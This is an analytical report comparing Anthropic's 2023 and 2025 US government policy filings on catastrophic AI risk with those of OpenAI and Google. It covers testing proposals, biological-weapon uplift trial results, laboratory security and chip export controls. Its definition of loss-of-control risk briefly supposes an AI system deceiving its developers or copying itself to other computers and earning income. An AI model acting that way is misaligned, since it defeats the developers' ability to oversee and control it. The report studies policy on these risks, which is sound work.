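# Catastrophic-risk content in Anthropic's 2025 policy filings

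## The filings and the consultations they answered

Anthropic is an American AI company that builds the Claude family of language models. Former OpenAI employees founded it in 2021. Like OpenAI and Google, it is a frontier developer, one of the few companies that train the most capable general-purpose AI models. Anthropic has long warned that the technology it sells could one day contribute to a catastrophe, and it has included some of those warnings in written comments to US government agencies.

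On 6 March 2025, Anthropic sent the White House ten pages of recommendations for a national AI Action Plan (Anthropic, 2025). It asked for government testing of AI models, tighter controls on chip exports, stronger security at AI laboratories and a large expansion of electric power, and it described the dangers mostly in terms of foreign adversaries, weapons and theft. Two years earlier, in its *AI Accountability Policy Comment* (2023), the company had written about models that deceive people and had asked for mandatory outside testing before release. The vocabulary clearly changed, but whether the substance did is harder to settle and depends largely on what one counts.

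### Requests for information

A request for information, or RFI, is a US agency's public call for written comments. The agency posts its questions and a deadline, anyone may answer, and the agency usually publishes the responses. An RFI creates no rule by itself. The agency does not have to respond to the comments, whereas it must respond to significant comments on a proposed binding regulation before making the rule final.

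Agency staff draw on the answers in their own work. In its *AI Accountability Policy Request for Comment* (2023), the National Telecommunications and Information Administration, a branch of the Commerce Department, promised to rely on the comments in drafting a report on how developers could assure the public that their systems are safe and trustworthy. Competitors, customers, journalists and legislators can read the answers too. *How Tech and Civil Society Are Nudging Trump on AI Policy* (Lima-Strong, 2025), published on the news site Tech Policy Press, summarised companies' submissions to the White House before the government had released any of them. Companies often publish their own. Anthropic posted a summary of its March 2025 filing under six headings, which it presented as a balance between "enabling innovation" and "mitigating serious risks".

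*The People Have Spoken*, a Harvard Kennedy School study of the Action Plan responses (Carvão, Yashiro and Jeloka, 2025), assumes that every respondent was trying to move federal policy toward its own values or commercial interests. Anthropic described its own motives in more public-spirited terms in 2023, when it told NTIA that it engages with policymakers to "decrease technological surprise", make the environment for AI development more stable and support thoughtful regulation. In its March 2025 filing, the company, which counts federal agencies among its customers, also asked the government to speed up its purchases of AI. Filing also lets a company claim some credit afterwards. In *Thoughts on America's AI Action Plan*, Anthropic remarked that many of the plan's recommendations reflected what it had submitted.

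### Catastrophic risk and its parts

In this report, catastrophic risk means the possibility that advanced AI causes mass casualties or harm on a comparable scale. It comes in two kinds. Misuse risk is the risk that people use an AI system to cause such harm, for example by building a biological weapon or mounting a cyberattack. Loss-of-control risk is the risk that a system causes such harm by acting against its developers' intentions, for example by deceiving them or copying itself to other computers.

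Government documents have covered misuse more readily than loss of control. Anthropic (2026) made this point in a comment to the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the Commerce Department body that tests AI models. The company argued that guidance from the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) covers outside attackers and people who deliberately misuse a system, but has no category for an agent that does harm without being hacked or misused. It pointed out that NIST had named misaligned goals and deceptive behaviour in an April 2024 draft of its risk profile for generative AI, then dropped the language from the final version that July. The company's examples, such as an agent that deletes more emails than its user meant, are far from catastrophic, but they also involve harm without hacking or misuse.

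"Risk content" here covers three things that a company may put in a filing:

- Dangers named: in 2023 Anthropic proposed testing whether models could "upload themselves to the internet and generate income".
- Forecasts of dangerous capability: in March 2025 it expected dramatic advances within two to four years, particularly in areas bearing on biological weapons and cybersecurity.
- Duties requested for developers: in 2023 it proposed that developers register any training run above roughly 10^26 FLOP with their home government before starting it. (A FLOP is one floating-point operation, a single step of arithmetic, and the total used in training measures the size of the run.)

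The three need separate counts because they can move in opposite directions. A forecast places little burden on a company and may even help it, since predicting enormously powerful products also advertises them. A duty binds both the company that asks for it and its competitors. A single verdict that a filing is "more" or "less" safety-minded than its predecessor would hide, for example, a rise in forecasts alongside a fall in duties.

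### Washington in early 2025

The two main filings went to very different governments. In October 2023 President Biden signed Executive Order 14110, under which developers of the largest models had to test them for safety and share the results with the government. Donald Trump revoked it on 20 January 2025, the first day of his second term. Three days later he signed Executive Order 14179, "Removing Barriers to American Leadership in Artificial Intelligence", and gave his staff 180 days to produce an AI Action Plan. In the judgement of Platformer's *The Trump administration's AI doomer moment*, the new order effectively ended the safety-testing requirements. (Casey Newton, who writes the newsletter, discloses that his fiancé works at Anthropic.)

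The White House Office of Science and Technology Policy (OSTP) took responses to its RFI on the plan from 6 February to 15 March. NITRD, the federal office that ran the consultation with OSTP, said the plan would set out the actions needed to "sustain and enhance America's AI dominance" and to keep unnecessarily burdensome requirements from hampering private companies.

Days after the RFI opened, Vice President JD Vance told an international AI summit in Paris that "the AI future is not going to be won by hand-wringing about safety". He also suggested that companies asking for regulation might be trying to crush their future competitors. David Sacks, the White House adviser on AI and cryptocurrency, has likewise spoken of a "doomer industrial complex". Anthropic filed its answer about three weeks after the Paris speech, and anyone drafting it would have known how officials were likely to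 react to the word "safety". In June 2025 the Commerce Department dropped the word from the name of its AI testing body, changing it from the AI Safety Institute to CAISI. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick complained at the time of regulation "under the guise of national security", so security language did not guarantee a favorable reception either.

The hostility did not last. Platformer reports that by 2026 the administration was discussing government review of new models before release, after Anthropic's Mythos model proved unusually good at finding ways to exploit software flaws. Anthropic wrote its 2025 filings before this change.

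On 24 April 2025, NITRD published 10,068 responses to the consultation, after removing duplicates and submissions that did not address the request. NTIA (2023) counted roughly 1,447 responses to its own consultation that year, about one seventh as many. Carvão and colleagues set aside 485 of the 2025 responses for lack of substance, including one that read "Please bring some data centers to Utah!" The rest came from companies, universities, trade associations, state governments, advocacy groups and private citizens. The Conference Board, a business research organisation, thought the responses were more useful as an outline of the disagreements between interest groups than as a roadmap for legislation.

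### Anthropic's filings, 2023 to 2025

Anthropic was answering such requests before either of the two main filings. Its 2023 comment to NTIA refers to an earlier comment on the federal government's strategic plan for AI research, filed in response to a 2022 request. The 2023 comment is still the natural baseline. It runs to 21 pages and answers eleven of NTIA's numbered questions in turn. Anthropic also treated it as a statement of position, saying in *Charting a path to AI accountability* that the recommendations captured some of its core policy proposals.

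In late 2023, NIST (2023) asked for help with tasks that Biden's order had assigned to it, including a plan for international AI standards. NIST's list of the comments it received includes one from Anthropic dated 2 February 2024. The comment's text has not been found, so its length and risk content are unknown. The gap matters because the comment falls between the two most important filings, and Anthropic wrote it while Biden's order was still in force.

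After the March 2025 filing, Anthropic commented on the Diffusion Rule, the January 2025 regulation that sorted countries into tiers for buying advanced AI chips. The Commerce Department had issued it as an interim final rule, publishing the regulation before taking comments, so this consultation, unlike the earlier one, concerned a specific text. Anthropic's *Comment on the Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025) urged the administration to keep the rule and strengthen it. *Securing America's compute advantage* (2025), the company's announcement the next day, made the case in terms of national security and economic prosperity. The administration soon said that it would not enforce the rule and would move to rescind it.

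| Date | Agency | Subject | Length |
|---|---|---|---|
| June 2023 | NTIA, Commerce Department | AI accountability policy | 21 pages |
| 2 February 2024 | NIST, Commerce Department | NIST's assignments under Biden's AI order | Unknown; text not found |
| 6 March 2025 | OSTP, White House | AI Action Plan | 10 pages |
| 29 April 2025 | Commerce Department | Diffusion Rule on chip exports | About 43,600 characters |

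The table is probably incomplete. In 2024 NTIA also consulted on open-weight models, which anyone can download. A search turned up no Anthropic comment on that subject, although the full docket may contain one. Federal agencies ran other AI consultations in these years, and Anthropic may have answered some of them. Page counts are also a poor measure of how much Anthropic said about risk. The 2023 comment is twice as long as the March 2025 filing partly because Anthropic repeated its recommendations, first in a summary and then under the individual questions.

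### Three readings

One reading of this record is that Anthropic kept its risk content in 2025 but reworded it in the language of national security. Another is that Anthropic kept pressing the government to prepare for dangerous AI while its competitors dropped the subject. The least flattering is that Anthropic, like its competitors, narrowed what it said, leaving out dangers it had once named and duties it had once asked the government to impose.

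These readings are partly compatible. The view that Anthropic was an exception rests on a comparison with other firms in 2025, while the view that it narrowed its risk content rests on a comparison with its own position in 2023. Anthropic could have narrowed that content and still been well ahead of competitors that cut back further. The claim that it kept its risk content does conflict with the claim that it narrowed it, though the answer may differ for dangers, forecasts and duties.

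Carvão and colleagues had a language model assign each 2025 response two of six "worldviews", and they also read 45 of the responses closely. They found little advocacy for safety in the industry and named Anthropic as a "notable exception". Their scheme treats "Safety Advocate" and "National Security Hawk" as separate labels, and the instructions to the model list "export control" and "adversary" among the hawk's typical phrases. A warning about catastrophic misuse written in security language could therefore receive either label or both, and the labels would not show whether the warning had kept its substance. The study also covers only 2025, and no published study appears to score the same firms' 2023 and 2025 filings on one scheme. Any claim about change over time therefore rests on reading the texts side by side and judging how far each agency's questions account for the answers.

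## The case that Anthropic kept the risk content in national-security terms

The March 2025 filing does not contain the word "catastrophic", and "safety" appears only in the names of government institutes and of a report in a footnote. The case that Anthropic still kept its risk content rests on what it told the White House in other words. Anthropic (2025) wrote that AI systems as capable as Nobel Prize winners could exist within two years, that its newest model had become better at helping with biological weapons, and that a Chinese competitor's model would answer questions about making them. It also called the next generation of models prime targets for theft.

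In the filing, Anthropic put its proposals on testing, chip exports and laboratory security under "Enhancing American National Security", and those on energy, federal procurement and economic data under "Promoting American Prosperity". Before both sections, Anthropic defined "powerful AI" and forecast when it would arrive. Much of the urgency in the later pages depends on that definition and forecast.

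### "Powerful AI" and its arrival date

Anthropic used "powerful AI", or "a country of geniuses in a datacenter" as shorthand, to mean systems that would match or exceed Nobel Prize winners in most disciplines, including biology and computer science. These systems could use every interface available to a person doing digital work, including the internet, and could control laboratory equipment, robots and manufacturing tools through digital connections. They could also work through complex tasks for hours, days or weeks, asking for clarification when needed.

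The definition names no dangers, but the abilities it lists are the ones that matter for catastrophic risk. Someone trying to produce a pathogen needs biological expertise and laboratory work. A system acting against its developers' intentions would get much further with internet access and long stretches of unsupervised work. Anthropic left its readers to make these connections. The next passage is headed "Taking the opportunities and risks of powerful AI seriously", but in it the company wrote only that the economic and national-security implications would be "tremendous".

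Anthropic states in the filing that powerful AI "will be built during this Administration", which ends in January 2029. It also gives a more precise but hedged forecast, that such systems "could emerge as soon as late 2026 or 2027". Anthropic was less cautious in the public summary on its website, where it said that it expected powerful AI to emerge in late 2026 or early 2027.

Readers mostly cited the firmer version. *What's up with Anthropic predicting AGI by early 2027?*, a post from the AI safety research group Redwood Research, quoted the website's wording as the company's official timeline for AGI (artificial general intelligence, roughly AI that equals people at most intellectual work). Its author knew of no other AI company with an official timeline and explained why he doubted this one. He also reported that Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark had confirmed in September 2025 that the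 company still held something like this view.

Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, has since moved the date back a little from late 2026. In *Policy on the AI Exponential*, published in June, Amodei (2026) wrote that powerful AI was likely if scaling laws, which describe how models improve when trained with more computing power, held "for only a year or two longer". That puts its arrival between mid-2027 and mid-2028, still within the current presidential term. Asianet Newsable's *Anthropic Co-Founder Jack Clark Sees AI Driving US GDP Toward $44 Trillion* (2026) quotes Clark as saying that "the singularity is here", by which he meant that AI had begun to speed up scientific discovery. He did not say that any system had all four properties in the filing.

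The forecast is good evidence of continuity in one respect, since Anthropic gave a short, checkable timeline to an administration with little patience for AI risk. It is weaker evidence of concern about catastrophe, because Anthropic also used it to support requests for power plants and federal AI purchases.

### The argument for government testing

The testing passage comes closest to a traditional argument about catastrophic risk. Anthropic said it expected dramatic advances within two to four years, citing the *International AI Safety Report*, a scientific review chaired by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio. As evidence, it reported that its own Claude 3.7 Sonnet, released two weeks earlier, showed "concerning improvements" in its capacity to support aspects of biological weapons development. Anthropic inferred from scaling laws that many other systems would come to have similar security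 implications.

Anthropic next cited DeepSeek R1, a model that a Chinese company had released free online. Anthropic said R1 did not itself have capabilities directly relevant to national security. In the company's tests, however, R1 answered most questions about turning biological agents into weapons, even when the wording made a malicious purpose obvious.

Claude was becoming more capable of giving dangerous help, but Anthropic trains its public models to refuse. R1 did not refuse but, on Anthropic's account, could not yet add much. The worry is a future model that can give dangerous help, does not refuse, and is available for anyone to download, because nobody could then recall it. Anthropic did not state this argument explicitly, but it concluded that the government must be able to assess any powerful model quickly, "foreign or domestic".

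It made four requests to that end:

- Keep the AI Safety Institute and build on its voluntary agreements with AI companies, so as to improve third-party testing for national-security risks.
- Direct NIST to develop national-security evaluations and a protocol for systematic testing, working with the intelligence agencies, the Departments of Defense and Homeland Security, and the developers.
- Give the government access to the classified computing facilities that thorough evaluations need.
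- Hire a team with both national-security and AI expertise to look for vulnerabilities and assess systems already in use.

These requests would inform officials without committing them to act. If a test showed that a freely downloadable foreign model was dangerous, the government would learn of the threat sooner but would have few ways to remove it. Testing is more useful for American models that have not yet been released, because the developer can still delay the launch or add safeguards.

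### The biological findings in the system card

A footnote to the claim about Claude cites Anthropic's *Claude 3.7 Sonnet System Card*, the technical document that accompanied the model. The card's findings are more mixed than "concerning improvements" suggests.

Anthropic measures its models against AI Safety Levels (ASLs), tiers of safeguards that become stricter as models become more dangerous. Claude 3.7 Sonnet was at ASL-2. ASL-3 applies once a model could significantly help people with basic technical training, such as an undergraduate science degree, obtain and use chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons.

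The most direct test was an uplift trial, an experiment that measures how much a model improves people's performance on a task. Participants had 12 hours over two days to draft a plan for acquiring a biological weapon. One group had only basic internet resources, while the other also had a version of Claude 3.7 Sonnet without its safeguards. The consulting firm Deloitte graded the plans. Outside participants averaged 24% without the model and 50% with it, and Anthropic employees averaged 27% and 57%. The uplift was therefore about 2.1 times. Anthropic regarded an uplift of up to 2.8 times as an acceptable risk and one of 5 times or more as a significant additional risk. One employee scored 91%, but no participant produced a convincing plan without critical failures.

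The evidence of improvement over the previous model, Claude 3.5 Sonnet (new), is also uneven. The two performed comparably in the uplift trial and on a virology test that combined text with images, where both beat the human baseline. Claude 3.7 Sonnet did better than specialists on 17 of 33 expert-written questions about biological weapons, similar to its predecessor's result and well below the threshold of 27. It scored slightly higher than its predecessor on four tests of laboratory skills. Deloitte's experts found it sometimes more accurate than its predecessor but still prone to errors that would have prevented real-world success. It scored 69.7% on a 13-step exercise in acquiring a virus. Anthropic would rule out ASL-3 capability below 50% and rule it in above 80%.

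Anthropic judged that the model gave better advice at key steps than before and made fewer mistakes at critical ones. It also judged the model "sufficiently far away" from the company's ASL-3 thresholds to release it under ASL-2. The filing includes the first judgement but omits the second, so a reader would have to open the footnote to learn that the model had stayed below those thresholds.

The omission is less serious than it looks, because policy made in 2025 would have to deal with the models of 2026 and 2027. Anthropic had also warned in the system card of a "substantial probability" that its next model would need ASL-3 safeguards. It turned them on as a precaution when it released Claude Opus 4 in May 2025, saying it could no longer confidently rule out that the model would help people with basic scientific training to develop such weapons. By 2026, Anthropic was deploying Claude Sonnet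 5.5 with special protections against chemical and biological misuse.

The claim of outside confirmation has weaker support. Anthropic told the White House that it had "validated" its insights in voluntary exercises with the American and British institutes that test AI models. The system card reports that both institutes tested Claude 3.7 Sonnet before release and that the results informed the company's decision, but it does not report that the institutes confirmed the biological findings. The footnote for this claim cites the June 2024 announcement of Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which cannot document tests of a model released eight months later.

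### The condition for mandatory testing

In one sentence of the testing passage, Anthropic wrote that if there is evidence that AI systems pose critical national-security risks, "developers like Anthropic should be required to test their systems for these risks". It added that the government must first acquire the capacity to produce and weigh that evidence. Testing would then become compulsory only after government tests had produced evidence and officials had judged it serious enough. Anthropic did not define "critical", name the official who would decide or suggest a deadline, and it left the requirement out of its list of recommendations.

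Some readers took the sentence for a firmer commitment. In a comment on Covarrubias (2025), *Anthropic's submission to the White House's RFI on AI policy*, Peter Wildeford summarised it as a request that the government mandate testing before release once a model reaches ASL-3. The filing mentions neither ASL-3 nor testing before release. If it had made that request, the question of mandatory testing could have arisen within three months, when Claude Opus 4 was released. The answer would still have been unclear, because Anthropic had said only that it could not rule out the danger, which is weaker than positive evidence of a critical risk.

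Amodei's later essays offer a rationale for making the duty conditional. In *The Adolescence of Technology*, Amodei (2026) complained that some of the most prominent voices of 2023 and 2024 had called for extreme measures without the evidence to justify them, and that a backlash was inevitable. In June 2026 he wrote that safety advocates, including Anthropic, had so far concentrated on measures that would keep options open, prepare for a fast reaction or show what was coming. His examples were transparency laws, chip export controls and data on AI's effects on jobs. "These are not enough," he added, "but they have felt like all that was possible." That describes the March 2025 filing fairly well, but it is the company's own account, given after the political mood had changed. It also shows that Anthropic's chief executive thought the requests fell short of the risk.

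Anthropic's proposal for government testing also faces a commercial objection. Jones (2025) noted in the Semafor report *Anthropic looks to chip and energy strength to secure American AI dominance* that such testing would not change much for Anthropic, which had already voluntarily submitted Claude 3.5 Sonnet to the American and British institutes. OpenAI had agreed to similar tests. The proposal is therefore weak evidence that Anthropic was making a sacrifice, although a testing requirement could still improve safety by binding companies that had not volunteered.

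### The laboratory-security requests

The longest list in the filing concerns security at frontier developers. Anthropic asked the government to:

1. set up classified and unclassified channels through which AI companies and intelligence agencies could share warnings, including reports of people misusing models;
2. organise regular cooperation between those companies and the intelligence agencies of the United States and its closest allies, to monitor adversaries' capabilities;
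3. make adversaries' AI development a top priority for intelligence collection;
4. speed up security clearances for people in the industry;
5. have NIST write cyber and physical security standards for the computer clusters that train and run AI models;
6. have NIST write standards for confidential computing, which keeps model weights and user data encrypted even while a computer is processing them;
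7. encourage stronger security through the requirements that federal agencies set when they buy AI systems;
8. have the Department of Energy and the Director of National Intelligence study what advanced security may become appropriate for "highly agentic models".

Theft has an obvious link to catastrophic risk, because anyone who copies a model's weights can strip out its safeguards, much as Anthropic did for its own uplift trial. Anthropic did mention misuse by "bad actors", but it used the words "most critically" to introduce a different worry, that the theft of a single frontier model could undermine the export-control regime by giving the thief the benefit of chips it could not legally buy. The main harm stated is therefore the loss of an American advantage, and the reader has to infer the threat to human life.

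The eighth request comes closest to addressing loss-of-control risk. Anthropic asked what might ensure "sufficient control over and security of" highly agentic models, meaning models that carry out tasks on their own. "Security" suggests protection against theft, but "control over" is hard to explain unless the model itself might do something its operators do not want. Defenders of the filing can also point out that some of the other measures would help against both risks, since a cluster that is hard to break into is often also hard for a model to copy itself out of.

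Still, this is half a sentence in the last item of a list. Anthropic asked for a study of requirements that "may become appropriate", set no deadline for it, and did not say what highly agentic models might do. An official unfamiliar with the concern would probably have read it as another item about espionage.

### Sorting the 30 recommendations

The passages above are the ones that support the argument for continuity. A fairer test is to check whether each recommendation in the filing plausibly lowers a catastrophic risk. There are 30 bulleted recommendations, not counting the four bullets that define powerful AI. The result depends heavily on the rule for deciding which ones qualify, so it is worth trying two.

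Under the strict rule, a recommendation counts only if it directly aims to find dangerous capabilities in models, detect misuse, prevent model theft or keep models under control. Under the loose rule, it also counts if Anthropic described a way it could indirectly lower the risk. Chip controls pass the loose rule because Anthropic argued that they slow adversaries' development of powerful AI. Energy passes because Anthropic argued that a power shortage could drive developers to countries where their models would be less secure.

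| Subject | Recommendations | Strict rule | Loose rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| Government testing | 4 | 4 | 4 |
| Export controls | 4 | 0 | 4 |
| Laboratory security | 8 | 5 | 8 |
| Energy | 5 | 0 | 5 |
| Federal procurement | 4 | 0 | 0 |
| Economic data | 5 | 0 | 0 |
| **Total** | **30** | **9** | **21** |

Five laboratory-security items pass the strict rule: channels for sharing warnings, two sets of NIST standards, purchasing requirements and the study of agentic models. Monitoring adversaries, collecting more intelligence and speeding up clearances support those measures but do not protect any model by themselves. The procurement and economic-data items fail both rules. Amodei later described labour data as part of preparing for powerful AI, but job losses are not a catastrophic risk in the sense of mass casualties.

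Thus 30% of the recommendations address catastrophic risk under one rule and 70% under the other. Nine of the twelve recommendations that make up the difference concern export controls or energy. Someone who accepts the argument for chip controls but rejects the one for power plants would count 16, just over half. They might reject the second because more power would also speed up the development of dangerous models.

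Even the strict count involves judgement. A harsher reader might drop the study, because it produces only advice, and the classified computers, because they are only as useful as the tests run on them, which would reduce the count from nine to seven. The count also gives equal weight to proposals that differ greatly in importance. Still, two features of the filing hold under any reasonable counting rule. Only one of the nine strict items, the agentic study, deals explicitly with control of the model, and none of the 30 recommendations would impose a general duty on frontier developers. The closest, on purchasing requirements, would affect only companies that sell to the government.

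Outside the bullets, Anthropic made two requests concerning developers. One is the conditional testing requirement. The other, in the conclusion, is that the government find ways to "encourage" companies to share more about how they develop, test and secure their models, moving toward a common standard of disclosure. The case for continuity is therefore good for forecasts and misuse risk, weak for loss-of-control risk, and weakest for duties on developers, especially when compared with the mandatory testing that Anthropic sought in 2023.

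### Whose evidence the filing cites

Five of the filing's seven footnotes cite work by Anthropic or Amodei: his essay *Machines of Loving Grace*, a company post arguing for targeted regulation, the Claude 3.7 Sonnet system card, the Claude 3.5 Sonnet announcement and the Anthropic Economic Index. The other two cite the *International AI Safety Report* and two press articles about data centres in the Middle East. The claim about DeepSeek R1 has no footnote.

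*Honest Brokers in AI Regulation* (Tran, Gueorguieva and colleagues, 2026) examines 2,664 substantive comments on 40 federal consultations related to AI. The University of Washington team used language models to extract the citations, then sorted the sources by type and checked whether commenters were citing their own organisations. At equal length, comments from governments, universities, civil-society groups and trade associations contained 1.7 to 2.4 times as many citations as those from businesses. A ten-page filing with seven footnotes looks typical of a business comment by this measure.

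Self-citation is also common. Of the 779 commenters in that part of the analysis, 55.8% cited themselves at least once, and businesses were not reliably different from other groups. But 38 commenters accounted for 54.8% of the 3,817 self-citations. Roughly one in seven of the 26,540 citations the team classified was a self-citation, compared with five of the seven footnotes in Anthropic's filing. The comparison is crude, because seven footnotes is a tiny sample and the team's method is more likely to miss a self-citation when the source is a website than when it is a research article. The published results also do not report Anthropic separately. Still, measurement error probably does not explain so wide a gap.

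Tran and colleagues argue that any commenter that draws mainly on its own work narrows the evidence before regulators. They did not examine the purpose of each citation, which matters here because only Anthropic could report how Claude performed without its safeguards, and few other developers were running comparable experiments. Future of Life Institute's *Human uplift trials* (2025), part of a comparison of seven AI developers published that July, lists such a trial for Anthropic and none for Google DeepMind, Meta, OpenAI, xAI, DeepSeek or Zhipu AI. Anthropic's testing proposals would also reduce this dependence on developers, since a government that ran its own evaluations would no longer have to rely on a developer's claims about what its models can do.

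This defence does not cover the claim about R1. Anybody could download that model, so Anthropic could have published its questions and results so that others could repeat the tests. It gave the White House one sentence on the test results, with no figures and no description of the method.

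## The case that Anthropic was the exception among AI developers

OpenAI and Google sent the White House their answers on 13 March 2025, a week after Anthropic. In its *Response to the National Science Foundation’s and Office of Science & Technology* (2025), Google complained that AI policymaking had for too long paid "disproportionate attention to the risks". Lehane (2025), writing as OpenAI's vice president for global affairs, proposed that companies work with the government on risk "on a purely voluntary and optional basis" and receive protection from state laws in return. Neither company recommended a new safety requirement for developers. Anthropic's conditional sentence on required testing looks bolder beside these two filings than it does alone.

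### The Harvard study

Carvão and colleagues, who made the broadest comparison of the 2025 responses, described Anthropic as an exception and found advocacy for safety otherwise "largely absent" from industry. Their working paper did not go through formal review. The researchers read 45 submissions closely and had Google's Gemini 1.5 Flash model label all 9,583 comments they considered substantive. They classed 16 of those comments as Big Tech and 249 as Small Tech, which included venture capital firms. They put the other 9,318 in "civil society", which included private citizens, trade associations and JPMorgan Chase.

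The close reading covered all 16 Big Tech filers, but few of them build frontier models. The group includes Verizon, Uber and Lockheed Martin, and Uber had no obvious reason to warn the White House about biological weapons. The claim that Anthropic was an exception among frontier developers depends on comparing it with about five companies: Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI.

Gemini gave most comments two of six worldview labels: accelerationist, responsible AI advocate, open AI innovator, safety advocate, public interest AI and national security hawk. To check the method, Carvão and colleagues compared Gemini's labels with those of OpenAI's GPT-4 Turbo. The two models agreed on about 99% of institution types but only about 85% of worldviews. The researchers chose Gemini for the full set because it cost much less. They also refined the instructions and corrected a few labels by hand,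 but they report no agreement figure for the final instructions and no comparison with labels assigned by human readers. Agreement between two models does not show that their labels are correct. Even if the 85% held for the Big Tech group, GPT-4 Turbo would have labelled two or three of the 16 filings differently, which is a wide margin for a finding about one company.

The limit of two labels per comment also means that the labels probably understate how much companies wrote about risk when they wrote at length about other things. The model was instructed to choose "National Security Hawk" whenever a comment emphasised American AI leadership in international competition. The White House had asked how to sustain American dominance, so most companies' answers would have met that test, leaving one label for everything else they wrote. If a company wanted American leadership, light regulation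 and government testing for biological-weapons risks, the model could reasonably label it a hawk and an accelerationist, and the testing proposal would not be counted in the totals. OpenAI's filing comes close to that description.

In the close reading, the researchers discuss Anthropic as both a safety advocate and a national-security hawk, which is a fair description of its filing. They also put Intel among the safety advocates, whom they define as those who give priority to "minimizing long-term and catastrophic risks from advanced AI". Their evidence is Intel's requests for secure areas inside processors, machine-readable records of supply chains, and federated learning, a way of training models on data that stays with its owners. These measures protect data and hardware. Nothing the researchers quote from Intel concerns mass casualties or a system that escapes its developers' control.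 If Intel belongs in the group, Anthropic was not the only exception. More likely, Intel does not belong and the category was too loose.

### Errors in the study's account of Anthropic

Carvão and colleagues also overstate what Anthropic requested. They write that it advocated "mandatory model evaluations", but two sentences later they quote the passage in which Anthropic made the requirement conditional on evidence. Elsewhere they credit the company with arguing for "binding regulation and red teaming of high-risk models" and for "government-mandated model classification". (Red teaming means deliberately attacking a system to find its weaknesses.) In its filing, Anthropic never mentioned red teaming or proposed classifying models, and the conditional requirement is the closest it came to proposing binding safety rules for developers in general.

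Carvão and colleagues quote Anthropic as warning, on page 6 of its filing, that the theft of a single frontier model could "collapse the export control regime". In the copy that Anthropic published, the wording on that page is "could significantly harm the entire export control regime". The researchers' other quotations from the filing match the published copy page for page, so they were probably working from the same text.

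The government's copy could still differ, and nobody appears to have published a comparison. NITRD altered some submissions before posting them, but only to remove proprietary, copyrighted or sensitive personal information, which would not turn "significantly harm" into "collapse". It is more likely that someone put quotation marks around a paraphrase.

Each of these errors makes Anthropic look stricter or more alarmed than it was, which exaggerates its difference from other companies. The finding still holds after they are corrected, but it is weaker. The other 15 companies do not consider required safety testing by developers in any of the passages the researchers quote, and IBM preferred voluntary impact assessments to mandatory outside audits.

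### OpenAI's bargain

OpenAI put its testing proposal under the heading of preemption, or federal law overriding state law. Lehane proposed that companies would volunteer to let the government test their models and would keep it informed about risks and capabilities. The Commerce Department would oversee the scheme, "perhaps by reimagining the US AI Safety Institute". In return, participants would receive classified threat intelligence, an easier route to federal contracts and protection from liability, including exemption from state rules on "frontier model security". His example of such a rule was SB 1047, a California bill on the safety of the largest models that the governor had vetoed in 2024. He acknowledged in a footnote that overriding state law would take an act of Congress.

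Under this arrangement, developers would probably face fewer safety duties than before, because testing is optional and the exemption is the reward for it. But the idea has some merit, since a company that would not share its models for nothing might do so in return for contracts and legal certainty. Anthropic wanted to build on agreements that companies had already signed voluntarily, and it offered companies that had not signed little reason to join.

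OpenAI mentioned catastrophic misuse only in a single parenthesis, which gave "cyber, CBRN" as examples of national-security risks that frontier models make worse. (CBRN stands for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear.) The two companies' remarks on the Chinese developer DeepSeek show the difference in emphasis more clearly. Anthropic objected to the answers that DeepSeek's R1 gave about biological weapons. OpenAI's Lehane wrote that DeepSeek's models "more willingly generate how-to's for illicit and harmful activities", citing identity fraud and intellectual property theft. He also warned that the Chinese government could compel DeepSeek to manipulate its models to cause harm.

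There is still some risk content in OpenAI's 15 pages. Under the strict rule that nine of Anthropic's 30 recommendations passed, at least four of OpenAI's proposals qualify:

- optional testing of models on secure federal premises;
- technical standards for evaluating frontier models and protecting against national-security risks;
- tools and classified intelligence to help companies counter cyber and CBRN risks;
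- security controls for model weights in foreign data centres.

Whether checking foreign models for back doors counts as a fifth is arguable. OpenAI's filing also includes forecasts. Lehane wrote that the American AI sector was approaching artificial general intelligence (AGI), and that computers, which had typically taken 20 years to beat humans on a new benchmark, now took one or two. He gave no date for AGI and presented its arrival as a source of prosperity and freedom.

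OpenAI offered much less on duties. One of Lehane's democratic principles was that developers and users should follow technical standards that keep AI safe, "being held accountable when they don't", but he did not say who would enforce this. The only concrete new obligation he proposed for AI companies in general was to provide computing power to public universities.

Lehane's section on copyright shows why national-security wording alone is weak evidence of concern about catastrophe. OpenAI wanted the government to protect AI training as fair use, which allows some use of copyrighted works without permission. Lehane called this "a matter of national security" and wrote that if Chinese developers could use any data and American companies lost fair use, "the race for AI is effectively over". A reader who judged filings by how often they mentioned national security would count this passage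 as evidence of concern about catastrophe, though it is about copyright.

### Google's case for restraint

Google conceded that AI "can be misused by bad actors" before turning to the costs of misguided regulation, but its recommendations contain more about risk than this opening suggests. Google asked for research partnerships with the national laboratories on cybersecurity and CBRN risks, joint work on data-centre security and confidential computing, and more sharing of threat information with industry. It also wanted the government, companies and allied countries to agree on protocols for finding and dealing with the national-security risks that frontier systems might pose. Several of these requests resemble items on Anthropic's laboratory-security list. Google included the protocols in the short public summary of its filing, so it was not hiding the subject from its general audience.

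Google also clearly opposed new rules for developers. It favored regulation of specific applications, "intervening directly only where demonstrably necessary", and federal preemption of state laws that affect frontier models. Like Anthropic, Google would make regulation wait for proof. But Anthropic named the duty that should follow if the evidence appeared, and it asked the government to build the capacity to look for that evidence. Google wanted research into similar dangers but did not commit to a rule if the research confirmed them.

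Google supported some restrictions connected with AI risk. It recommended preserving the existing guidelines on the government's own use of AI in national security, which include restrictions on use and minimum practices for managing risk. But those guidelines constrain federal agencies, and they would cover Google's products only when an agency used them.

### The filings side by side

The table compares submissions from five developers and the Frontier Model Forum, a non-profit that the leading developers support. The entries for Microsoft and Meta come from passages that Carvão and colleagues quote or summarise, so a company marked "Not quoted" may still have raised the subject.

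| Filer | Dangers named | Testing | Duties on developers | Preemption of state law | Copyright |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Biological weapons, cyber risks, model theft; a brief reference to control of agentic models | Government evaluations, building on voluntary agreements | Testing "should be required" if there is evidence of critical risks | Not mentioned | Not mentioned |
| OpenAI | Cyber and CBRN in one parenthesis; espionage, back doors | Voluntary, in exchange for legal protections | No specific safety duty | Requested, with SB 1047 as an example | Protect training as fair use |
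| Google | Misuse by "bad actors"; cyber and CBRN as research subjects | Protocols and standards developed with industry | None requested | Requested for laws affecting frontier models | Preserve fair use and data-mining exceptions |
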